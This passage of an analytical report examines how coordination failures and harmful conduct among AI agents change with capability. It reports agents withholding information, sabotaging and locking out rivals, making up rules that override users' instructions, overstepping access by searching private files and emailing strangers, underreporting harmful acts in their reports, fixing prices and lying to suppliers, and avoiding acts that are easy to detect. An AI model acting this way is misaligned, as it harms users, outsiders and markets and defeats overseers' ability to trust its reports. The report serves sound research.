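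These agents worked alone, and repeating a failed call differs slightly from repeating a finished step, which is MAST's most common failure. The copying effect might still matter in a group, where the transcript can also contain other agents' mistakes, but Gumaan didn't test this.

### Failed delegation

*Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) tested 27 open-weight models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on financial tasks such as judging credit risk and summarising company reports. In separate setups, each model answered directly, acted as a single agent with tools, and filled every role in a group of agents. In the group, a supervisor had to pass the task to one of three specialists and then report the result.

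| | Direct answer | Single agent with tools | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 99.67% | 79.92% | 72.01% |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |

A completed run is one that returned a valid response, whether or not it was correct. In the groups, the typical breakdowns were a supervisor that never delegated the task and a handover that failed. Coordination doesn't explain all of the 28 percent of group runs that weren't completed, because 20 percent of runs with a single agent weren't completed either. Adding the other agents raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

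The single agent improved on direct answers far more than the group did, with average relative gains in answer quality of 4.85 and 0.36 respectively on the paper's index. The index divides by the direct-answer score, so a few datasets where that score was near zero could explain much of the difference.

The published completion rates are averages over all 27 models, so they don't show how quickly delegation failures decline as models get larger. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, could not run as an agent on most tasks, either alone or in a group. For a model this weak, a coordination failure rate reflects little more than its inability to operate the framework.

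### Two agents with half a puzzle each

A longer ladder comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, who tested 11 models ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent should usually be able to solve, then gave half of the information to each of two copies of the same model. The two exchanged messages until one of them announced an answer. The "tax" is what the pair loses by having to coordinate:

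tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with half each

Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over 50 runs. The single agent could revise its answer once, so that the pair wouldn't have an advantage merely from going over the problem several times.

The weakest models lost about half of their single-agent score when they worked in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost something. The average scores were 0.35 for pairs of GPT-4.1-nano, 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.93 for GPT-5. GPT-4.1-nano's low score is partly due to weaker puzzle solving rather than poor coordination. The chart behind the claim of a steady decline sorts the models by their average loss, which guarantees a smooth slope. The loss falls steadily with capability only to the extent that this order matches an independent measure of capability.

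Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four habits. The agents stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask each other for missing information, didn't combine what they knew before answering, and accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding a prompt instruction against each habit recovered 38 percent of the loss (95 percent interval, about 24 to 52 percent).

The most useful result for extrapolation comes from a statistical model that Sun and colleagues fitted to predict the loss from features of the conversation, such as its length and how often the agents disagree. When tested on a language model left out of the fitting, it ranked the losses well but got their size wrong. All 11 language models also lost most on spatial puzzles, less on questions about relationships and least on constraint-satisfaction puzzles. Results from weaker models could therefore have shown which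 of these tasks a new model would lose most on, but not how much it would lose.

Mixed pairs scored higher than the average of what each model scored with a copy of itself. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano together scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which took the first role, while their same-model pairs averaged 0.64. Both scores are still far below the 0.93 that GPT-5 scored with a copy of itself. A company that combines a frontier model with cheap subagents may still see some of the small models' coordination failures.

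Coordination is also easiest with two agents. *Silo-Bench* (2026) likewise divides information among agents. In its tests, pairs of agents using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B performed 15 to 49 percent worse than a single agent, and groups of 50 performed 80 to 100 percent worse on the harder tasks. Developers who use a better model to run larger groups could lose more performance to coordination failures than before.

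### Capable models that coordinate badly

In the puzzles, better models were generally better partners. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports a different pattern in a game where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need pieces from the others to finish their own tasks. A public list shows who holds what, agents can send as many messages as they like, and they keep any piece they share. Each agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue.

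The researchers also automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the agents decide whether to answer them. When software answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
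|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks in the normal game. When requests for information were answered automatically, o3 played almost perfectly, so it could ask for information and submit its work. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were withholding information, and they found agents giving strategic reasons for this in their private notes. A small bonus for sharing information improved the results of models that withheld it.

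Withholding doesn't fully explain o3-mini's results, though. The model answered 95 percent of requests in the normal game, yet completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the volume of messages rather than refused to help.

Yadav and colleagues also conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. Across the eight models they tested, the correlation between performance in the game and a popular chatbot rating was 0.16. With only eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78 (calculated for this reference), so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The result for o3 is good evidence that a more capable model can be a worse partner, but the study can't show how often this happens.

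A newer set of models showed a similar contrast. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams of identical agents in ALEM, a survival game in which they explore, make tools and fight. Some goals require agents to coordinate, for example by striking the same rock at the same moment or finishing a job that a teammate has just started. The game scores coordination goals and basic goals separately, each as a percentage of the maximum.

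The 13 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the hardest setting, Gemini scored 13.8 percent on basic goals and GPT-5.4 scored 11.8, well within the margin of error. On coordination, Gemini scored 17.5 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 4.2, and Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 8.8. GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more often than Gemini did (48.9 trades to 29.3), so it wasn't simply ignoring them. But it revived fallen teammates half as often and seldom managed the actions that needed precise timing.

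The two strongest models had only ten runs each, but their 95 percent intervals for coordination, 13.5 to 21.5 and 2.0 to 6.6, do not overlap. The models had about the same basic ability in this game but differed fourfold in how well they coordinated. A projection based on a general capability score would have missed that difference, as it would have missed the one between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT.

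### Newer Claude models building a game

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments include more capable models than the other comparisons across models do. They test only Claude models, which avoids differences between developers, but a change from one model to the next might reflect Anthropic's training choices rather than capability.

In the fantasy game project, the newer models merged far more of their code changes than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did. To find out whether the agents were actually working together, Anthropic also measured code sharing. If p_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote, then the agent's code sharing is

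Σ p_f (1 − p_f) / Σ p_f

In a hypothetical example, an agent that wrote all of one file and half of another would score 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17, while an agent that worked only on its own files would score 0.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files and shared very little code. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both merged most of its changes and shared a relatively large amount of code, although sharing was low for every model in absolute terms. Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus or Mythos, which suggests that something other than general capability explains Sonnet 5's results.

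Human programmers also divide up their work to avoid conflicts, so keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure. It becomes one when the parts have to fit together and nobody makes sure they do. The experiment can't show how much this mattered, because even Sonnet 5's games were bad.

The merge rate also fell as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, most steeply for the two older models. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, whereas prompts had recovered over a third of the loss in the two-agent puzzles. Agents can probably follow an instruction to ask a partner for missing facts more easily than one to organise 80 programmers.

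### Whom to believe

Agents in a group also have to decide which other agents to trust. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based entirely on reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The agent isn't told this, but the scouts' reports overlap, so it can notice when one scout keeps contradicting the others.

Newer models did better at this in all four versions of the test. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. The scouts followed a script, so the experiment measures how well a single agent handles bad information, not how a group behaves. It also covers only lies that honest reports can expose, and scouts who all told the same lie would be harder to catch.

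The "hidden profile" experiment presents the opposite difficulty. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among them. To choose correctly, agents have to mention facts that only they have, and the others have to give those facts enough weight to abandon the apparent consensus.

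An agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When the facts were spread across a group, groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 runs, and groups built on the other models in 17 to 36 percent. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority 31 percent of the time, if a tie counts as a failure (calculated for this reference), so groups built on most of these models did about as badly as chance or worse.

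The failure rate therefore dropped from at least 64 percent to about 15 percent with a single model. Anyone who tested only the other models and assumed the next one would match the best of them would have overestimated Mythos 5's failure rate by a factor of four. With 400 runs per model, chance can't explain a gap that large. But only one model improved this much, so it's impossible to tell whether other developers' models will improve at a similar level of capability or whether something specific to Mythos 5's training was responsible.

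An agent that only became more suspicious would catch more liars but also dismiss more colleagues who had a decisive fact. Mythos 5 improved on both tests, so it must have become better at judging when to trust, at least in situations like these.

### Do larger models defer more?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about deference in their May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that better models make group failures worse because those models agree too readily. "Topology" in the title means who sees whose messages, and in what order.

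Groups of four agents decided on 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. In one arrangement, the agents responded in turn, each seeing everything the earlier ones had written, and the last one made the decision. In another, the four judged the application separately and a fifth agent combined their verdicts.

When the agents spoke in turn, those built on Llama 3.2 3B agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors. Those built on models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 percent of errors. This is the main evidence that agents defer more as models get larger.

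Two other results in the same paper point the other way. The share of approved applications depended on the order in which the agents spoke, but it depended on it much less with the larger models:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of speaking orders | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| Lowest approval rate | 36.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Highest approval rate | 95.4% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
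| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 19.0 | 6.1 | 8.4 |

The gap between the most lenient and the strictest order shrank from 59 points to about 22. Bajaj and colleagues nevertheless write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale. The third problem they report, approving almost everyone, also became less severe. When the agents judged separately, the 3B group approved 95 percent of applicants with low credit scores and all of those with high scores. The 70B group approved 75 percent and 90 percent, respectively.

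Near-total agreement is compatible with a smaller effect of order. If later agents always accept the first verdict, the group's decision is the first agent's, and order matters only because it determines who goes first. The larger models may defer more but start from verdicts that differ less between roles, so changing who goes first has less effect. Such deference would still be a serious weakness, because the other three agents would add cost without improving the decision.

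High agreement alone doesn't prove deference, since agents that read the same application may reach the same verdict independently. Some of the paper's claims are also hard to reconcile. Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone. But the first agent in a sequence sees only the application, so it is effectively working alone. If the others agree with it 99.9 percent of the time, changing the order shouldn't produce a 22-point gap unless the roles differ by about that much on their own.

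The claim about scale is also based on a comparison of only three models, one small and two large. The paper lists Mistral-7B among the models tested but reports results only for the two Llama models and Qwen. All three are much weaker than any of the Claude models in Anthropic's experiments.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They cover separate ranges of capability and set different problems. The loan agents could all see the whole application, whereas the hidden-profile agents each held facts that the others lacked. Deference could increase between 3 and 70 billion parameters, remain common in most recent models, and decline in a model like Mythos 5. Nobody has yet tested for that pattern in a single series of increasingly capable models. For now, the loan study is a good reason not to assume that deference declines steadily, but a poor basis for predicting that frontier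 models will defer more than today's.

### Four patterns of change

The failures in these studies changed in roughly four ways, and each would mislead someone relying on weaker models in a different way.

| Pattern | Examples | Likely error when projecting from weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Fades steadily | Repeating failed calls within one model family; losses in two-agent puzzles; believing a liar | Right direction, wrong size |
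| Fades only at the top | Ignoring facts that only one agent holds | Rate far too high |
| Changes form | Merge conflicts giving way to agents that work apart | The old failure seems solved and the new one goes uncounted |
| Persists or varies by model | Poor joint action in ALEM; withholding information; losses in large groups | A capability score predicts too much improvement |

The failures that fade steadily mostly depend on skills that also improve a single agent, such as keeping track of facts and noticing contradictions. The failures that persist depend more on what an agent chooses to do for other agents, or on how many other agents there are. This explanation is tentative, and the hidden-profile test does not fully fit it. Mentioning a fact and weighing it fairly seem like ordinary skills, yet most models that could solve the problem alone did not use them in a group.

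The pattern also depends on which model a ladder ends with. Without Mythos 5, the hidden-profile failure would have gone into the last row of the table. Some failures now in that row may move to a higher row once researchers run the same tests on newer models. An apparently steady decline may also level off. The step from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 removed most of the loss in two-agent puzzles, but the remaining loss could have a different cause that further model improvement doesn't affect.

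## Does harmful conduct between agents decrease as models improve?

Whether harmful conduct between agents decreases depends on the model, and sometimes on how its developer trained it. Agents often coordinate badly because they lack a skill that better models have, but sabotaging a rival or fixing prices with one takes skill. Better models can therefore fail at fewer tasks and still do more harm, unless they also become less likely to attempt it.

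### Attempting and succeeding

Let a be the share of runs in which an agent attempts some harmful act, and s the share of those attempts that succeed. The per-run rate of completed harm is

h = a × s

A weak model can have a low h because it seldom attempts harm, or because it attempts harm often and fails. The published rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a stronger model that attempted harm just as often would do much more damage. The numbers in this table are invented.

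| Model | Runs with an attempt (a) | Attempts that succeed (s) | Runs with completed harm (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| D (strongest) | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

Completed harm rises twelvefold from A to C, although C attempts harm less often. It then falls from C to D, because D makes a third as many attempts and C's success rate was already close to the maximum. A researcher who stopped at C would probably have predicted that D would be worse, and one who tested only A might have called A safe, even though it attempts harm four times as often as D.

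Since s can't exceed 100 percent, better skills could multiply C's rate by at most 1.25. Persistence also raises s, because each retry is another chance to succeed. Once most attempts succeed, any large change in h has to come from a. The damage per act has no such limit, so expected harm can keep growing after h levels off.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model, in which three copies of the model had to rewrite the same program in different languages. The agents didn't know about each other at the start. They began sabotaging each other once they took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction.

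Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. It could end by force, when one agent locked the others out, by passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all three agreed. Some conflicts never ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or not at all. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98 percent of the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With 120 episodes, the 95 percent interval for that rate is about 94 to 99.5 percent (calculated for this reference).

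The truce rate measures only how episodes ended. Anthropic's figures therefore count an episode as a truce even if a Mythos agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. A study that recorded whether sabotage occurred at least once would count the same episode as a failure. By that measure, Mythos 5 might look hardly better than Opus 4.6, because the agents improved mainly in how quickly they repaired the damage. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents removed their harmful programs, apologised to each other and asked a human to decide.

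Anthropic concludes that being better at a task doesn't make a model better at getting along with others, and that capable models can resort to force sooner. This is compatible with the 98 percent figure, despite the apparent contradiction, if skill helps with both fighting and negotiating. Anthropic suggests that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. A model that understands its rivals can see that they have conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, but it can also see how to lock them out.

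A truce doesn't always give users what they asked for, either. When agents settled the dispute with a contest, the losers dropped their users' instructions because of a rule the agents had made up. Asking a human would have been safer, though slower.

These results may not apply to groups that mix models. A truce needs every agent's consent, so a single refusal can prevent it. Two Opus 4.6 agents might well refuse terms that three Mythos 5 agents would accept, and a Mythos 5 agent grouped with the two Opus agents could decide that force was its only option.

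### Harm set off by ordinary errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that occurs without a rival to provoke it. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, such as a missing file or a web page that won't load, when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. For example, an agent has melted down if it searches unrelated private files for a substitute for a missing file, but if it just reports that the file is missing, it has only failed at its task.

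The team gave agents simple requests and simulated one of seven errors in each run. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 65 percent, the agent did at least one thing that the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, rated as medium or high in severity. The rate was 11 percent when a program lacked a component it needed and 92 percent when a website refused further requests. In 406 successful runs without an error, the judge found only one medium-severity act and none of high severity. The 65 percent therefore applies to runs that hit one of these errors. To estimate the rate across all its runs, a company would have to multiply it by the share in which its own agents hit such errors.

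Of the five systems tested, only Magentic-One is a multi-agent system. The others are Codex, Claw Code, HAL Generalist Agent and, in a small pilot, Claude Code. Most of the harm fell on users and outsiders rather than on other agents. In one Magentic-One run, the agents couldn't download a dataset, so they searched its owner's website, found a résumé with contact details and sent the owner an unsolicited email through a simulated email tool.

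The study records whether an agent planned, attempted or completed each act, so it separates a from s more clearly than most studies do. The table compares four systems that all ran on GPT-5, with 228 error runs each. We calculated the first and last columns from the published counts and rates.

| System | Harmful acts per run | Plans that became attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Plans that succeeded |
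|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 1.21 | 91% | 59% | 53% |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 1.68 | 98% | 72% | 70% |
| Codex | 1.18 | 74% | 85% | 63% |
| Claw Code | 0.79 | 78% | 58% | 45% |

The multi-agent system falls in the middle, so several agents were neither clearly safer nor more dangerous than one. The systems also differ in their tools and permissions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working in a group. The same model committed more than twice as many harmful acts per run in HAL as in Claw Code, so the framework also affects the amount of harmful conduct.

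### Did more capable models melt down more?

Jha and colleagues tested whether the risk of a meltdown rises with capability, which they call an "inverse scaling law". They compared four successive generations of models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (nano, mini and full). They ran each model in both Codex and Magentic-One.

Five of the 13 types of harmful behaviour became more common at every step of both comparisons: searching the local machine, searching websites too widely, reading unrelated local files, getting around limits on remote access, and weakening the security of a connection. The other eight, including making false claims and contacting outsiders, did not rise consistently. Jha and colleagues call the evidence limited.

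If capability had no effect, a given behaviour would rise at every step of both comparisons about once in 72 times, so about 0.2 of the 13 should do so by chance (calculated for this reference, ignoring ties). Five did, which is far more than expected. But the five are closely related, since an agent that explores more will probably do all of them more often. Together they may show only that the more capable OpenAI models explored more when something went wrong. That fits the rest of the study, in which runs with meltdowns were longer than other runs with errors, and extra reasoning effort didn't prevent meltdowns.

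The pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that the pattern may not hold across developers. At least one medium- or high-severity act occurred in 53 of its 80 runs, or 66 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 76 percent. The pilot used four of the seven errors, all of which caused frequent meltdowns. On the same four errors, the other models averaged 83 percent (both calculated for this reference, giving each error equal weight). Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than the average, even though half of its runs used a setting that pushed it to keep going until it reached its goal. That setting increased harmful acts from 39 to 52. Claude Code may account for some of the difference. Jha and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as much less likely to misreport what it did, but more capable and creative in its meltdowns.

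Harm can also grow without users noticing if agents don't disclose it. GPT-5 mentioned 74 percent of its completed harmful acts in its final reports, compared with 42 percent for GPT-5.2 and 44 percent for GPT-5.4. The judge's counts don't depend on these reports because it could read the whole trace, but a company that relied on the reports would have seen a smaller share of the harm after upgrading from GPT-5.

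### Agreeing on prices

Unlike a meltdown, price fixing doesn't need an obstacle to trigger it, because it is profitable. Anthropic's pricing game was a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product choose their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit.

Suppose n sellers with a cost of c each charge a higher price p, and customers buy D units in total. Each seller earns (p − c)D/n per round. A seller who undercuts the others very slightly takes almost the whole market and earns nearly (p − c)D, but only until the others retaliate. If retaliation ends all profits and each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, keeping to the high price pays as long as

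(p − c)D / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ (p − c)D, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three sellers to sustain collusion, the chance of another round has to be at least 67 percent, rising to about 88 percent for eight sellers. Under these assumptions, collusion is a reasonable strategy for a profit maximiser that expects to keep meeting the same rivals. A more capable agent whose only goal is to maximise profit has no reason to stop colluding.

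In the version with a private channel, the agents began moving towards agreed minimum prices in the first round, when one offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers of the same product would also end up charging the same amount. Prices that stayed well above cost would suggest collusion, in which case blocking messages between agents will not be enough to prevent it, because agents can coordinate through the prices they post.

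Recent Claude models can collude in this game, but Anthropic published no comparison between models, so the results don't show whether newer ones collude more.

### Sharing a limited resource

Agents can also do damage as a group when none of them intends harm. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Agents too weak to write working programs like these would have put less strain on the system, but only because they lacked the skill.

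GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests cooperation by having agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and only the strongest could sometimes sustain it. This suggests that better models cooperate more, at least when they have to work out that taking too much now leaves everyone with less later.

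Being able to work this out doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic also had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could talk to each other, but they all arrived at the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. Anthropic gives this as an example of copies of a model thinking alike and doesn't report which models do better.

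Some models that reason at length before acting have cooperated poorly, as o3 did in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, did far better in the same game, so reasoning alone can't explain the lack of cooperation. Reasoning may help an agent carry out whatever strategy its training favours.

### Capability or training?

Vending-Bench allows a better comparison between models because one organisation, Andon Labs, has run it on a series of releases. In the basic version, an agent starts with $500, manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

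Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deceptive tactics, such as lying about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a partial return to the earlier conduct.

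| Model, oldest first | Final balance in the basic version | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | Cartels and deception |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Cartels and deception |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Less price fixing, no other deception found |
| Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Frequent cartels, lying in negotiations |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which is also the source of the balances for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, explains the difference by a change in training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests, so general capability rose while harmful conduct in the simulation fell. This comparison is the most direct evidence that harm depends on training, because Anthropic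 knew what it had changed. It isn't a controlled experiment, since the two models presumably differ in other ways too.

After Anthropic dropped this training, Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 agree to fix prices, raise its drink prices by about 34 percent and threaten a price war against sellers who charged less. Anderson therefore overstates the result by writing that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared. The training may have increased the behaviour without being its only source, as one would expect if collusion is profitable.

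The comparison also fits the view that harm increases with capability, if the relevant capability is business skill. Opus 4.8 paid about 30 times as much to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. An agent that negotiates so badly may also be worse at deceiving others. Lowering Opus 4.8's reasoning effort nearly doubled its final balance, to $5,787, but Opus 4.7 earned $7,971 at the same setting. Dropping the training seems to have reduced both skill and dishonesty, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

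Results from other models make the skill explanation less convincing. In five Arena runs with GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, only Fable 5 proposed price fixing, and it came last. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude. If harm simply rose with business skill, Fable 5 should have finished ahead of GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude and gave ethical reasons, so its good conduct doesn't seem to come from inability alone. When Opus 4.8 refused, its reasoning was mostly about the risk of punishment. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but a refusal based on fear of getting caught would be less likely to survive a change in the rules.

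In another set of simulations by Andon Labs, cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about 10 percent of the time even if the two models were equally prone to collude (calculated for this reference). Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8, so the extra emails explain only part of the difference.

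The agents also often realised they were in a simulation, and sometimes used this to justify what they did. They might be more careful with real customers. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, though it lied to suppliers and fixed prices. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do the most harm. If that is right, further training is least likely to reduce the harmful behaviour that tests are worst at finding.

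The newest result in the series is the least well documented. TechFeed, citing RuntimeWire, reports that Claude Opus 5 colluded with rival agents in a July Arena round. Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Opus 5 finished the round with about $7,000, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. It also led the basic version with an average of $11,182, so Anthropic appears to have restored the business skill that Opus 4.8 lacked. One round can't show whether collusion returned along with that skill, but it suggests that a lower rate of deception on other tests doesn't rule out price fixing.

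The two explanations partly concern different factors in the formula. Capability has its clearest effect on *s*, since a more skilled agent completes more of what it attempts. The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 suggests that training has a large effect on *a*. Capability also affects *a*, because capable agents notice more options and persist for longer, which is probably why exploration rose across the OpenAI models. Still, predictions that a frontier model will be able to do harm are much more reliable than predictions of how often it will try.

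Anderson expects different kinds of training to cause different problems. Training agents to serve a coordinator may make them defer too readily to a group, while rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution may encourage it to take credit for others' work. Training them to compete may lead to exploitation. He also warns that penalising bad behaviour whenever a monitor detects it can teach models to hide it if the behaviour still earns a reward. A falling rate of observed harm could therefore mean either that agents attempt less of it or that monitors miss more of it.

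Developers can change their training between releases, so even a recent attempt rate may be a poor guide to the next model. Andon Labs published its assessments of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart. Someone projecting from Opus 4.8 would have expected less collusion from its successor, but Fable 5 started every cartel in the Arena runs.

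## Can the failure rate of one agent be scaled up to a group?

One agent's failure rate is not enough to predict how often a group will fail. An agent's mistake may pass unnoticed into the next agent's work, another agent may catch it, or all the agents may make the same mistake at once. Tests of single agents don't measure how often each of these happens, so scaling up their results requires an assumption about how errors combine. The simplest assumption is that agents err independently, but this underestimates how often language models make mistakes together, and it may be least accurate for the strongest models.

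### Errors along a chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of agents completes a job in 50 steps. Each step goes wrong 2 percent of the time, whatever happened in the others, and nobody checks the work. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

If an agent has a 2 percent chance of making an error at each step, independent of the other steps, and a single error spoils the result, a 50-step job fails about 64 percent of the time. A model with a tenth of that error rate would fail about 10 percent of the time over 50 steps, but 63 percent of the time over 500. A company that gives better agents proportionally longer jobs may therefore see no drop in its failure rate.

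Adding a reviewer can greatly reduce the failure rate. If it catches 80 percent of the errors at every step, the chance that at least one survives falls from 64 to 18 percent. But a reviewer built on the same model may be unable to detect some of the first agent's errors. If it can't detect half of them and catches 80 percent of the rest, it removes only 40 percent overall, and the chance that at least one survives is 45 percent.

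Errors that share a cause can also make a chain fail less often than the independent calculation predicts. An agent might misread the task in 2 percent of runs and then get every step wrong, but make no mistakes in the other runs. Each step then has a 2 percent error rate, but only 2 percent of jobs fail. With the same error rate per step, the failure rate for the whole job can be anywhere from 2 to 64 percent, depending on how strongly the errors cluster.

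### Errors in a vote

When agents vote, shared errors do the opposite and make the group less reliable. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. If each agent is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

M(q) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.2, M(q) is 5.8 percent. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a misleading phrase in the question, makes all five agents wrong with probability s. If each agent's overall error rate is p, its error rate on the remaining questions is q = (p − s)/(1 − s). The majority is then wrong with probability s + (1 − s)M(q). The table compares two hypothetical models, using figures calculated for this reference.

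| Share of each agent's errors that have a shared cause | Majority wrong, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time | Majority wrong, if each agent is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Half | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| All | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Five copies of the better model with fully shared errors are wrong 10 percent of the time, which is more often than five copies of the weaker model with independent errors. The better model's group falls behind that weaker group once more than about 57 percent of the better model's errors are shared. If both models share their errors to the same degree, the better model always produces the better group, so the reversal matters in practice only if errors become more alike as models improve.

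Researchers usually measure this similarity with the pairwise correlation ρ, which is 0 when two agents' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more attempts can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 3.3 here. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise finds that when every pair in a group is equally correlated, the group's error rate approaches a fixed limit as the group grows, which may be above zero.

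The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. In the half-shared case with the weaker model, ρ is 0.44 and the majority is wrong 11 percent of the time. If questions instead vary gradually in difficulty, with individual error rates following a beta distribution, the majority is wrong 17 percent of the time (calculated for this reference), even with the same average error rate of 20 percent and the same correlation. Similarly, Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't reveal how often three or more models are all wrong together. That rate can only be found by testing the models on the same questions and counting how often they all fail.

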